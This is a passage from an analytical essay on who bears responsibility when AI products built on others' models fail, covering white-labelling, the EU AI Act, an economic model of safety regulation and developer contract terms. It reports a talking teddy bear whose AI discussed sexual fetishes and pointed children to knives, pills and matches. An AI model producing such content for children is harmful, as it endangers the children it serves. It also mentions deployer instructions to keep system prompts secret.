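Even so, accounts differ about whose work the model is. GDN Online carried the announcement's description of a model that Humain commissioned and MiniMax delivered. *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cites an expert who described MiniMax as the supplier of a foundation for "overseas indigenous model development". That ambiguity could let each company claim the model as its own country's achievement when it does well, and point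 to the other's part in it if it gives dangerous advice.

If MiniMax did the further training itself, as the headline suggests, it had much more control than IBM has over a stranger's version of Granite. It was also publicly linked to the result. This makes humain-m3 close to the best case for a reputation bond on a derivative, and not at all typical of the models on Hugging Face.

Humain-m3 was trained on more than one trillion tokens of Arabic text on top of MiniMax-M3's original training. Humain reported an average score of 89.37% on seven Arabic tests, 9.03 percentage points above the original, according to *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. After a change of that size, customers can't assume that the original's safety record still applies. According to GDN Online, Humain let researchers and developers try the model before its safety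 training was complete, and planned to publish the weights in October, after that training finished.

MiniMax seems to have gained from the disclosure. Dou reported in *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World's First Arabic LLM Built on China's MiniMax-M3* that MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 11.3% the next morning but closed only 1.8% higher, a one-day rise that could easily have other causes. But developers have a commercial reason to want credit for successful derivatives, and a developer that has publicly taken credit will find it harder to deny a connection after a failure.

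The connection between a derivative's name and the original developer may weaken with each generation of fine-tuning. If a software firm fine-tuned humain-m3 for clinics and called the result "Humain Medical", a patient would have no reason to think of MiniMax.

### When the modifier takes on legal duties

A model's name can easily lead people to blame the wrong company, so regulators might prefer to impose duties directly on whoever changed the model. Williams and colleagues are cautious about this. Makers of derivatives are numerous and often small, and some will not know that they have weakened a safeguard. Heavy duties could drive them out of the market. But if regulators deal only with the original developers, they can't step in when somebody else makes a model dangerous. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that it is not allowed to do itself.

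They recommend voluntary guidance for both groups and binding rules for original developers, who would have to consider in their risk assessments how others might modify their models. Many possible duties, such as monitoring what customers do, would be impractical for open weights. Regulators should also watch for harm from modified models, and add duties for some of the developers who modify them if the other measures are not enough.

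For that last step, Williams and colleagues sketch a test of which makers of modified models should be covered. The original model must already be regulated, and the makers must either have knowingly made significant changes to its safeguards or have some other reason to believe that their changes could create unacceptable risks. Makers who met the test would register with a regulator and show either that their changes had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that they had taken effective measures against it.

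The firm behind CareNotes would probably fall outside this test. It weakened the warnings by accident, and Williams and colleagues are mainly concerned with dangers larger than one assistant's bad advice about painkillers. However, they would count an explicit warning from the original developer as one reason for concern. IBM could therefore help, with little effort, by documenting which kinds of fine-tuning tend to weaken Granite's safeguards. A firm that had read this warning could no longer say it had no reason for concern.

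The EU uses a simpler measure. Its AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, and guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 explain when somebody who modifies such a model becomes a provider too. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original:

*C*(modification) > ⅓ × *C*(original).

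Few derivatives will come near that. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and they report that the EU's AI Office expected very few makers of derivatives to be covered.

A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply if you know how much the original developer used, and it spares thousands of small firms from paperwork. But it is a poor guide to danger. In the same research, most improvements to finished models raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase. Removing safeguards can also take little computing power. The CareNotes firm could strip them from a model and remain far below the threshold, although it might still have duties under other laws, such as those on medical devices.

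Even humain-m3 would probably not reach the one-third threshold. For a model of fixed size, training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so one trillion tokens of extra training would exceed a third of the original compute only if MiniMax had trained M3 on fewer than three trillion. Developers of large models normally use many more. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on 14.8 trillion.

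Humain could still be a provider if it offered the model in the EU, because the AI Act's definition includes a company that has a general-purpose model developed for it and places that model on the market under its own name or trademark. Such a company can have duties under the Act without doing any of the training, while a firm that changes a model's behaviour with a small amount of fine-tuning may have none.

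## White-labelled products and hidden suppliers

HUMAIN credited MiniMax in a headline, but many companies that build a product on another company's model never disclose it. Suppose a small software firm sells a health assistant under its own brand and rents the model from IBM through an API. A patient who gets dangerous advice will blame the firm, even though IBM still runs the model and may have been better able to prevent the mistake. White-labelling can therefore reduce attribution to the supplier (*a* in the incentive test) almost to zero while the supplier keeps much of its control.

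### Why both companies may prefer silence

The firm has several reasons not to name IBM. Customers and investors may value the assistant more if they think the firm built the technology itself. Customers who don't know the supplier can't buy from it directly for less, and the firm can switch to another model without explaining why. Staying unnamed also lets IBM sell to hundreds of such firms without risking its reputation on how carefully each sets up its product.

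As an invented example of how much silence might be worth, suppose IBM has $100 million of future profit at stake, the firm has $10 million, and the assistant has a 4% chance of a serious failure each year. If both names are prominent, people blame each company for 60% of failures, since they sometimes blame both. If only the firm's name appears, people blame IBM for 5% and the firm for 95%.

| | IBM's expected loss | The deployer's expected loss | Total |
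|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm, both names shown | $2.4 million | $0.24 million | $2.64 million |
| Small firm, IBM hidden | $0.2 million | $0.38 million | $0.58 million |
| Large bank, both names shown | $2.4 million | $24 million | $26.4 million |
| Large bank, IBM hidden | $0.2 million | $38 million | $38.2 million |

Hiding IBM saves the small firm and IBM about $2 million a year between them without making the assistant any safer. The firm loses a little more, but IBM could make up for that with a lower fee. If a bank with $1 billion at stake hid IBM, the blame would fall on the bank, which has more to lose than IBM. The two would therefore be better off naming IBM unless the bank had some other reason for silence. On this reasoning, concern for reputation encourages silence most when the visible company is small, which is also when its reputation bond is weakest.

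### The argument for one visible name

There is still a good argument for showing users a single name. The patient knows where to complain, and the firm can't excuse itself by pointing to a supplier. A company that takes all the blame also has a reason to choose its supplier carefully and pay more for a safer model, as the travel agencies do in Tsoy's analysis. Supermarkets' own brands work this way. Shoppers rarely know which factory filled the tin, but the supermarket does and can switch factories. The law can support this by treating a company that sells a product under its own name as the maker.

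For this to work with AI, the visible company needs enough to lose. Suppose IBM could spend $1 million on medical testing that would cut the chance of a serious failure by two percentage points. With its name hidden, IBM would save only $100,000. The small firm would save $190,000, so the testing would not be worthwhile even if they shared the cost. The bank would save $19 million, so it would be willing to pay IBM to do the testing.

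The bank also has to know that the testing is worth buying, but it is large enough to demand evidence before it signs. The small firm would probably have to accept IBM's standard terms. In both cases users have one visible company to hold accountable, but only the bank is likely to have both the motive and the bargaining power to make the supplier more careful.

### How Cursor's customers found Kimi

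Some suppliers do not want to stay hidden. Cursor, an American company whose software helps people write code, released a coding model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. Its launch post described the model as "frontier-level" and reported a score of 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, up from 47.9 for the previous version. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor credited the gains to its first run of "continued pretraining", which means more of the large-scale training that produces a base model. The post did not name the model Cursor had started from.

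Users soon found out. In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user asked whether the product was a fine-tuned version of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Users had reportedly seen the model's internal name in the web address the software sent its requests to. VibecodeHQ's blog post *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* adds that Moonshot's head of pretraining, Yulun Du, found Composer 2's tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) identical to Kimi's. Du publicly asked one of Cursor's founders why the company was not respecting the licence or paying fees, but later deleted the post.

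Moonshot's licence for K2.5 lets people use and modify the model freely, with one added condition. A commercial product based on it must "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2.5" if the product or service has more than 100 million monthly users or brings in more than $20 million a month. Cursor had announced in November 2025 that its revenue was running at more than $1 billion a year. That is about $83 million a month, well above the revenue threshold if the condition applied to Cursor.

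It is unclear whether the display rule applied to Cursor. On 20 March, Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor and wrote that Cursor used the model through the host Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). A commercial agreement could have replaced the display rule with other terms, but the statement did not include them. The exemption for certified hosts in Moonshot's later licence for Kimi K3 would cover an arrangement much like Cursor's, although nothing shows that the Cursor dispute led to it.

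Aman Sanger, another of Cursor's founders, admitted that it had been "a miss" not to mention Kimi in the launch post. Lee Robinson, a vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base. If so, Cursor's own training used roughly three times as much as Moonshot's:

0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3.

That is nine times the European Commission's one-third threshold, so Composer 2 is very different from a relabelled copy. Cursor probably had more control over the model's behaviour than Moonshot did, and customers who blamed Cursor for a bad answer would often have been right.

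The exposure seems to have done little damage to anyone involved. Cursor left its price unchanged, and its next model, Composer 2.5, used the same base, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Fireworks AI now advertises its part in the work and names Kimi on the same page. Moonshot got credit for supplying the base of a successful product. Cursor is a private company, so it has no share price to indicate investors' reaction, and no figures for cancelled subscriptions are public. The case is also a weak test of how customers would react to harm, because they had learned only of an omission.

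The Moonshot case shows that a supplier can be easy to find when a product's users are programmers who inspect its network traffic. Patients using a health assistant are much less likely to look. Moonshot also had a reason to want its name on the product, since a developer that gives away its weights may get little from a successful product except recognition. A paid supplier may not have that reason.

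### What Apple says about Gemini

Google gets money and some recognition from Apple. On 12 January 2026 the two companies announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Google (2026) published the joint statement on its blog, but Apple did not put it in its online newsroom, according to GadgetGuy's *Siri to get new lease on life*. The statement gave no price, but *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* describes reported terms of about $1 billion a year, with Apple fine-tuning the models and controlling the interface.

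Apple presented the result, Siri AI, in June and released it in beta with its autumn software. Apple's launch announcement, *WWDC26* (2026), does not mention Google or Gemini. Neither does the assistant's consumer web page, where Apple calls it "Powered by Apple Intelligence", so customers who read only these pages would not learn that Google was involved.

Apple discloses more on a page for researchers, where it describes a family of five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google" but does not name Gemini. Two of the models run on the customer's device and three on servers. The most capable, which handles complex reasoning and multi-step tasks, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud under Apple's privacy system.

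Apple's executives also took care to separate the product from Google's. At a press event on launch day, software chief Craig Federighi said that "we use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers", according to Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). He added that Apple did not use the Gemini app, Google Search or Google's way of delivering its models, according to Miller's *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI* (2026). Part of the confusion arises because Google uses "Gemini" for both its models and its own assistant. The two companies' assistants are separate, although both use Gemini models, as Lovejoy explains in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* (2026).

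If Siri AI gives someone dangerous advice, most users will blame Apple, which seems reasonable because Apple does a good deal of the safety work. It trains the models further in many languages, adds separate models that check for sensitive content, and has native speakers try to provoke bad answers. Apple also has an enormous business to protect and can afford to examine what Google supplies. It resembles the bank in the example, so the argument for one visible name is strongest here.

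Journalists know about Google's part, so a serious failure could still damage Google's reputation. But they would find it hard to tell which company had caused the failure. Unlike Granite, the version that Apple started from may not be available for outsiders to test. Asking the public Gemini model the same question would provide weak evidence at best.

### The teddy bear that changed suppliers

A small company with a hidden or changeable supplier is much harder to hold to account. Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear from the Singapore toymaker FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. On 13 November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear had discussed sexual fetishes in detail and told testers where to find knives, pills and matches.

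OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later for breaking its rules on protecting children. FoloToy stopped selling all its toys and promised a safety audit. OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to act quickly, because it had recently begun a partnership with Mattel, one of the world's largest toymakers. Futurism noted that the suspension could add to the pressure on OpenAI to police its customers. The suspension also cost OpenAI only one small toymaker's fees, whereas Google would lose about $1 billion a year if it cut off Apple.

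Once reporters know a supplier's name, that company can be blamed for a competitor's answers, and some of the blame placed on OpenAI was inaccurate in this way. FoloToy let customers choose among several models. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* attributes the advice about knives, pills and matches to tests with a model from the French developer Mistral. The sexual conversations came from GPT-4o. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported the advice about matches alongside OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy and did not mention Mistral in that passage.

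FoloToy resumed sales after what it called a "full week of rigorous review". It was then hard to tell whose model the bear used. AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, Kumma now used a chatbot from ByteDance's Coze platform. But Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 on the web page where customers choose a model. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy replied when asked whether OpenAI had restored access.

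In December PIRG found that the bear no longer explained how to light matches or talked about fetishes, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The improvement could be due to the newer model, FoloToy's added safeguards or both.

It was still unclear who supplied FoloToy's model when PIRG published another report in March 2026. FoloToy continued to advertise GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that the toymaker's access was still revoked. Landymore considers three explanations in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. FoloToy might be lying about the model, might have opened a new account under another name, or might be running one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which OpenAI can't switch off.

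Opening a new account would have been easy. PIRG testers tried to sign up as developers with five AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card, and only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for children. The testers built an imitation AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

OpenAI replied that its rules apply to everyone who uses its API and that it runs automated checks to protect minors. It had said earlier that toymakers were responsible for keeping children away from unsuitable content. But OpenAI could easily have asked new customers whether they made toys before anything went wrong. Publicity gave it a reason to cut off FoloToy afterwards. The sign-up tests suggest that four months later, the publicity had not given OpenAI or most of its competitors enough reason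 to check who their customers were.

### Several companies' instructions in one answer

Even when users know every company involved, they may not know which one shaped an answer. The model receives the developer's standing instructions, then the deployer's, and then the user's question. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how these system prompts build up in layers. Each company can normally see only its own, and users see none. Some deployers also tell the model to keep the instructions secret, and Microsoft suggests a line to that effect in its sample text for customers.

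For example, a developer might instruct its model to add a warning to any medical answer, and a health firm might then instruct it to answer in one cheerful sentence. Each instruction is sensible alone, but together they could produce a cheerful answer with no warning. The developer's instructions are supposed to take priority, but Neumann and colleagues cite studies in which models struggle to follow complex instructions, particularly in long conversations.

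Their own experiment tested whether it matters where information appears. They gave six commercial models 50 descriptions of people, covering matters such as religion, ethnicity, health and political opinion. Each description appeared either in the system prompt, as if a deployer had put it there, or in the user's message. In one part, the models wrote about different groups of people, and the researchers measured how positive or negative the text was. In the other, the models ranked groups in 40 scenarios about sharing out resources.

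All six models showed more bias in their descriptions when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater for larger models. In the ranking tasks, putting the information there could also move results further from the ranking the models gave without it. A user who suspected bias and repeated the question in an ordinary chat window might therefore get a fairer answer and wrongly conclude that nothing was wrong.

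Neumann and colleagues could change only the deployer's instructions, because developers keep their own prompts private. Their study shows that a hidden instruction can change an answer in ways its author may not expect. It doesn't measure what happens when the developer's and deployer's instructions conflict, because that would require access to both. Neumann and colleagues recommend including system prompts in audits, which would help an investigator work out whether the developer or the deployer had caused a failure.

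### "Intel Inside" and "powered by"

Some suppliers pay to make their brand visible to buyers of the finished product. Computer buyers rarely see the processor in their machine, so in 1991 the chip maker Intel began paying part of the advertising costs of computer makers that displayed its "Intel Inside" logo. Marketing scholars call this ingredient branding. It lets buyers reward the supplier for a good component, but also makes it easier for them to blame the supplier for a bad one.

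In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions wrong. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave an answer that was wrong from the fifth significant digit. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed accurate arithmetic. After a public outcry, during which IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip, Intel agreed to replace any flawed Pentium on request and set aside $475 million for the cost. Intel had spent the previous three years teaching buyers, through its "Intel Inside" campaign, to care who made their chip. The campaign may have added to the outcry and the cost, but it is unclear by how much, since reporters would have named Intel even without the logo.

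A "powered by Granite" label would have a less predictable effect, because a language model's mistake may come from the deployer's instructions. The Pentium chip made the same mistake in every computer, and anyone with a calculator could check the answer.

The label also changes what each company gains from being careful. Suppose the small health firm could spend $150,000 reviewing its system prompt, which would cut the chance of a serious failure by two percentage points. IBM's testing still costs $1 million and has the same effect.

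| | What IBM saves by testing | Worth $1 million? | What the firm saves by reviewing its prompt | Worth $150,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM hidden | $100,000 | No | $190,000 | Yes |
| "Powered by IBM Granite" | $1.2 million | Yes | $120,000 | No |

When the product carries the label, IBM takes more care and the firm takes less, because some people now blame only IBM. IBM could solve this by licensing its logo only to firms that carry out the review, but a firm doesn't need a licence just to state which model it uses.

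Labels can also be false or unwelcome. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG found more than two dozen toys that were said by their sellers to use leading AI models. At least five named Gemini, although Google forbids developers to use it in products for children. Parents might take the name as a sign that Google had approved the toy. By searching shops for its name, a developer could at least find some of the customers it ought to question, which would be impossible if the sellers didn't name the model.

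### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

For some rebranded products, European law places legal duties on the company whose name is on them. The EU AI Act has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. The provider, normally the company that developed the system, must manage its risks, document and test it, make human oversight possible and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

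Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system already on the market if it puts its own name or trademark on it. If a bank buys a finished credit-scoring system from a software firm and rebrands it, the bank takes on the provider's duties, even if it changes nothing else. A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. For rebranding alone, the article allows for a contract that allocates the duties differently, so the name on the product does not always show who must carry them out.

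The software firm then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must still cooperate closely with the bank and supply the information, technical access and help that the bank needs to comply. An original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That exemption is of little use to the software firm, because its credit-scoring system was high-risk from the start.

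A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system on Granite and sells or uses it under its own name is the provider from the start, without needing Article 25 to make it one. IBM is then the supplier of a component, and Article 25 requires the bank and IBM to set out in a written agreement what information and assistance IBM will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. It is hard to see how IBM could make such an agreement with a bank that had downloaded Granite without telling IBM.

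The provider must describe in its technical documentation how it used other companies' pre-trained systems. Regulators can ask for this documentation, so they could trace a fault to a supplier that users had never heard of. The provider must also put its own name on the system or its packaging, but the Act doesn't require it to show users the model supplier's name.

These rules would not normally cover Siri AI or Composer 2, which are not built for high-risk uses. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Separately, since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand what the models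 can and cannot do, although most open-source models are exempt from this requirement.

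## How developers and deployers divide the work of safety

Article 25 puts most of the duties for a rebranded high-risk system on the company whose name is on it, which seems sensible because that company knows best how it will use the system. But if the law makes the deployer responsible for reaching a certain level of safety, the developer may leave more of the work to the deployer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses an economic model to show that such a rule can make the finished product less safe than no rule.

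### Two companies and one level of safety

The simplest version of the model has one developer and one deployer, and safety is a single number that starts at zero. A regulator first announces any minimum safety levels. The companies then bargain over δ, the developer's share of the product's revenue. Next, the developer raises safety to β₀. The deployer sees the result and raises it to β₁, the safety of the finished product. If either company refuses to take part, both earn nothing.

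Customers pay *r* for each unit of final safety, so revenue is *r*β₁. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so each improvement costs more than the last. The payoffs are

developer: δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

deployer: (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety work is for each company.

The developer has to predict what the deployer will do, so it is easiest to solve for the deployer first. Another unit of safety earns the deployer (1 − δ)*r* and costs it 2*c*₁(β₁ − β₀) at the margin. It stops when the two are equal:

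β₁ = β₀ + (1 − δ)*r* ÷ 2*c*₁.

The deployer therefore adds the same amount however much the developer has done. This means that every unit the developer adds reaches the finished product and earns the developer δ*r*. The developer's marginal cost is 2*c*₀β₀, so its best choice is

β₀ = δ*r* ÷ 2*c*₀.

Suppose *r* is 2, the companies share revenue equally (δ = 0.5) and both cost parameters are 1. The developer raises safety to 0.5 and the deployer adds another 0.5, so final safety is 1.0. Each company receives 1 in revenue, spends 0.25 and keeps 0.75.

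### How a weak rule backfires

Suppose a regulator requires the deployer's finished product to reach 0.9, a level it already exceeds. As long as the deployer still makes a profit, its best response is now the larger of 0.9 and β₀ + 0.5.

If the developer does nothing, the deployer has to do all the work. That costs 0.9² = 0.81, and the deployer's share of the revenue is 0.9, so it keeps 0.09, which is still better than leaving the market. The developer keeps all of the 0.9 it receives, compared with 0.75 if it invested as before. It therefore stops investing, and final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

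Without the rule, a deployer that started from zero would have stopped at 0.5, and the developer would have earned only 0.5.

In this example, every floor between 0.75 and 1.0 makes the product less safe. The loss is largest just above 0.75, at almost a quarter of the product's safety. Below 0.75, the developer does better by investing as usual. A floor above 1.0 requires more safety than the companies would have provided, so it cannot make the product less safe, but the developer can still leave most of the work to the deployer. With a floor of 1.2, the developer would add only about 0.10, just enough to keep the deployer from quitting, and the deployer would make no profit.

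Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, some floor on the deployer will backfire whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The range of floors that backfire is narrower when the deployer gets most of the revenue. If the developer's share were 20% in the example above, only floors between 0.9 and 1.0 would backfire.

The companies might also renegotiate their shares after the regulator announces the rule. This can keep the developer working on safety without preventing the backfire. In one of the paper's examples, *r* is 1 and the floor is 0.49, slightly below the unregulated level of 0.50. The companies choose the split that maximises their combined payoff, which raises the developer's share from 50% to about 88%. The developer then reduces its safety work only from 0.25 to 0.245, but final safety still falls to 0.49 and the deployer makes no profit.

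### Why floors on both companies can help both

The result changes if the regulator also sets a minimum for the developer. The table uses the same numbers as before, with revenue shared equally.

| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Deployer must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
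| Developer must reach 0.6 and deployer 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With both floors, the product is safer and each company earns more than it would without any rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a pair always exists in the one-number model if both companies get some revenue. Each floor they use is slightly above what that company would have done anyway.

Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue, so both do too little. They could agree that the developer will aim for a safety level of 0.6 and the deployer for 1.2. But once the developer had reached 0.6, the deployer would earn 0.85 by stopping at 1.1 and only 0.84 by keeping its promise. Stopping at 1.1 would leave the developer with 0.74, less than if it had never made the agreement. A regulator can solve this problem with a rule that holds both companies to their promises.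 The researchers suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation of their own industry.

The regulator would have to choose the levels well. In the example, both companies do best with floors of 1.0 and 2.0, and floors above 1.5 and 3.0 would leave them worse off than no rule. A regulator that didn't know their costs could easily miss the useful range.

Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies could invest in performance as well as safety. Weak floors on the deployer backfired in these games too. In related simulations, they varied how much investing in one made the other more expensive. When only the deployer faced a floor, the developer put all its effort into performance and left safety to the deployer.

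### Adding the developer's reputation

The payoffs contain nothing for reputation, but it is simple to add. Suppose that each unit of final safety protects future profit worth *m* to the developer. Its payoff becomes

(δ*r* + *m*)β₁ − *c*₀β₀²,

and its best choice without a binding floor becomes β₀ = (δ*r* + *m*) ÷ 2*c*₀. In the example, that is (1 + *m*) ÷ 2. The deployer adds 0.5 as before, so final safety is 1 + *m*/2.

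With a floor of 0.9 on the deployer, the developer can still do nothing and receive 0.9(1 + *m*). It prefers to invest if

(1 + *m*)(1 + *m*/2) − (1 + *m*)²/4 > 0.9(1 + *m*).

Dividing both sides by 1 + *m* leaves 0.75 + *m*/4 > 0.9, so the developer keeps investing when *m* exceeds 0.6. Since each unit of safety earns it 1 in revenue, the developer must value its reputation more than 60% as much as that revenue. As *m* rises past 0.6, the developer's investment jumps from 0 to 0.8, and final safety jumps from 0.9 to 1.3.

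Hiding the developer's name lowers *m* because, as in the incentive test, the stake is multiplied by the chance that people attribute a failure to the developer. Suppose *m* would be 2 if everyone always knew whose model it was. If people blame the developer for 60% of failures when its name is shown, *m* is 1.2 and the developer invests despite the floor. If they blame it for only 5% when its name is hidden, *m* is 0.1 and it invests nothing. Without the floor, the developer would have invested 0.55 even with its name hidden, and final safety would have been 1.05. A weak rule for deployers is therefore most likely to backfire when the product is white-labelled.

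Hiding the developer also moves blame to the deployer. If each unit of safety protects future profit worth *n* to the deployer, the condition for the developer to keep investing becomes

*m* + 2*n* > 0.6.

The deployer's stake, *n*, counts double here because a deployer with more to lose adds more safety on its own, so a developer that invests gets a share in a considerably better product than the floor guarantees. A large bank with an *n* of 0.4 would keep even a hidden developer investing, but a small health firm with an *n* of 0.05 would not, since 0.1 + 2 × 0.05 is only 0.2. This supports the earlier argument that one visible name can be enough if the company behind it is large.

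### What the model leaves out

Customers often can't see how safe a product is, as the discussion of reputation showed, but the model is built on the assumption that they can and will pay for every unit of safety. If safety hardly affects sales, the companies will do little safety work without a rule, so a weak rule has less of it to displace. Backfiring is therefore a bigger concern for visible kinds of safety, such as accurate answers, than for protection against rare disasters.

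It also assumes that the deployer can replace whatever safety work the developer leaves undone. Making that work more expensive for the deployer doesn't remove the problem. If the deployer's cost parameter were 2 instead of 1, unregulated safety would be 0.75, and a floor of 0.7 would still make the developer cut its work from 0.5 to about 0.11. But a deployer can't fix some faults at any realistic price, because it can't retrain a model that it rents through an API. A developer that did nothing about those faults could have no product to sell.

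In the model, the deployer can only add safety, but real deployers can also remove it, for example when fine-tuning on a clinic's notes makes an AI system stop giving warnings. A rule for the deployer is much easier to defend in that case, because the deployer caused the problem.

The most important omission may be that developers also sell their own products. OpenAI sells ChatGPT and uses much of the same safety training in the models it offers to other companies. OpenAI would be foolish to abandon that training because a new law made banks responsible for their chatbots. The temptation to cut safety work is greater when the work helps only deployers, such as testing how a model behaves with a bank's instructions, and when the developer has no large service of its own.

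Competition among deployers can also affect how much they invest in safety. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) analyse a developer that fine-tunes and runs models for two competing firms. They find that policies that increase price competition can leave the firms with too little profit to justify improving their products, whereas policies that increase quality competition always benefit consumers. Their analysis covers quality in general, so the findings apply to safety only if customers can compare how safe the products are. If they can, publishing comparable test results would encourage safety better than driving down prices.

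### What developers' contracts require

A contract could hold both companies to their promises without a regulator. The developer would commit to its 0.6 and the deployer to its 1.2. In practice, large developers' standard terms require much of the deployer and guarantee very little about how safe the model will be, so they are closer to a floor on the deployer alone.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has special requirements for high-risk uses, including personal advice on health, law and money, and decisions about jobs and loans. Suppose a clinic builds an assistant on Anthropic's Claude and a patient asks whether to take ibuprofen with warfarin. A qualified person would probably have to review the answer before the patient saw it, and would remain responsible for its accuracy. The clinic would also have to tell the patient that it had used AI. General information about how a drug works is exempt.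 A deployer that connects Claude to equipment that could injure someone must enforce limits on things such as speed or dose independently of the model's output.

These requirements are demanding, and a clinic that followed them would catch many mistakes, whichever company had caused them. But the clinic pays for the reviewer, and Anthropic does not promise any level of accuracy in return. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide the model "as is" and require customers to judge whether its answers suit their purpose and to warn users to check factual claims independently.

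OpenAI took a similar approach in its May 2025 agreement, which made business customers solely responsible for judging whether answers were accurate and appropriate. OpenAI also promised that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. This is the closest either company comes to accepting a minimum standard, but the strength of the promise depends on how specific the documentation is. A revised agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, so some details may have changed.

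OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, add rules for particular products. OpenAI does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and customers who use them in healthcare are responsible for complying with the law. Users of its agents are responsible for the agents' actions and for supervising them in proportion to the possible consequences.

Under these terms, a deployer usually can't use its contract to enforce the developer's safety work. This doesn't show that developers neglect safety, because a developer can do a great deal of safety work and still refuse to guarantee the result, particularly when nobody can predict every answer a model will give.

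### Who pays when somebody sues

An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's legal costs and damages. Developers indemnify their customers mainly against claims that the model or its answers infringe copyright or other intellectual property. These indemnities don't cover a patient's injury.

Customers lose OpenAI's indemnity for its models' answers if they disabled, ignored or failed to use relevant filters or safety features, so deployers have a financial reason to leave those features on. A developer could do the same for injuries by promising to cover claims against deployers that kept its safeguards on and passed agreed tests. That would reward deployers for taking care and give the developer a direct financial stake in whether injuries occur.

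Developers can require customers to indemnify them against injury claims. OpenAI's 2025 agreement required customers to cover third-party claims related to the applications they built. If a patient sued OpenAI over a clinic's assistant, the clinic could have had to pay even if the model had caused the mistake. The indemnity Anthropic requires is narrower and applies to claims related to the customer's inputs or to use that breaks the rules. Anthropic might argue that any bad answer is related to the question that prompted it, but a clinic that had followed the rules would have a better case than under OpenAI's wording.

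Both companies also limit what each side can recover from the other, generally to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose a small firm pays $2,000 a month for a model, and a patient wins $2 million from the firm because of a fault in the model. The firm could normally recover at most $24,000 from the developer. The limit applies to both sides, but not to the indemnities. A customer's duty to cover the developer can therefore cost far more than a year's fees, while the developer's only comparable duty concerns intellectual property.

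Anthropic's terms also rule out claims for lost goodwill. If a fault in Claude ruins the clinic's reputation, the clinic can't recover that loss from Anthropic, and Anthropic generally can't recover from the clinic if the clinic's carelessness damages Anthropic's reputation.

These clauses reduce the developer's expected cost from a failure, so they weaken its incentive much as a lower *m* does. But they don't bind a patient who never signed the contract, and an insolvent customer can't honour an indemnity.

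Patients can't enforce the contract either. OpenAI's 2025 agreement expressly gave outsiders no rights, so a patient could not have sued a clinic under it for breaking OpenAI's rules. Both companies send most disputes with customers to arbitration, which is usually private, so if a clinic and a developer argue over whose mistake hurt a patient, the public may never learn the answer.

### Control that stays with the developer

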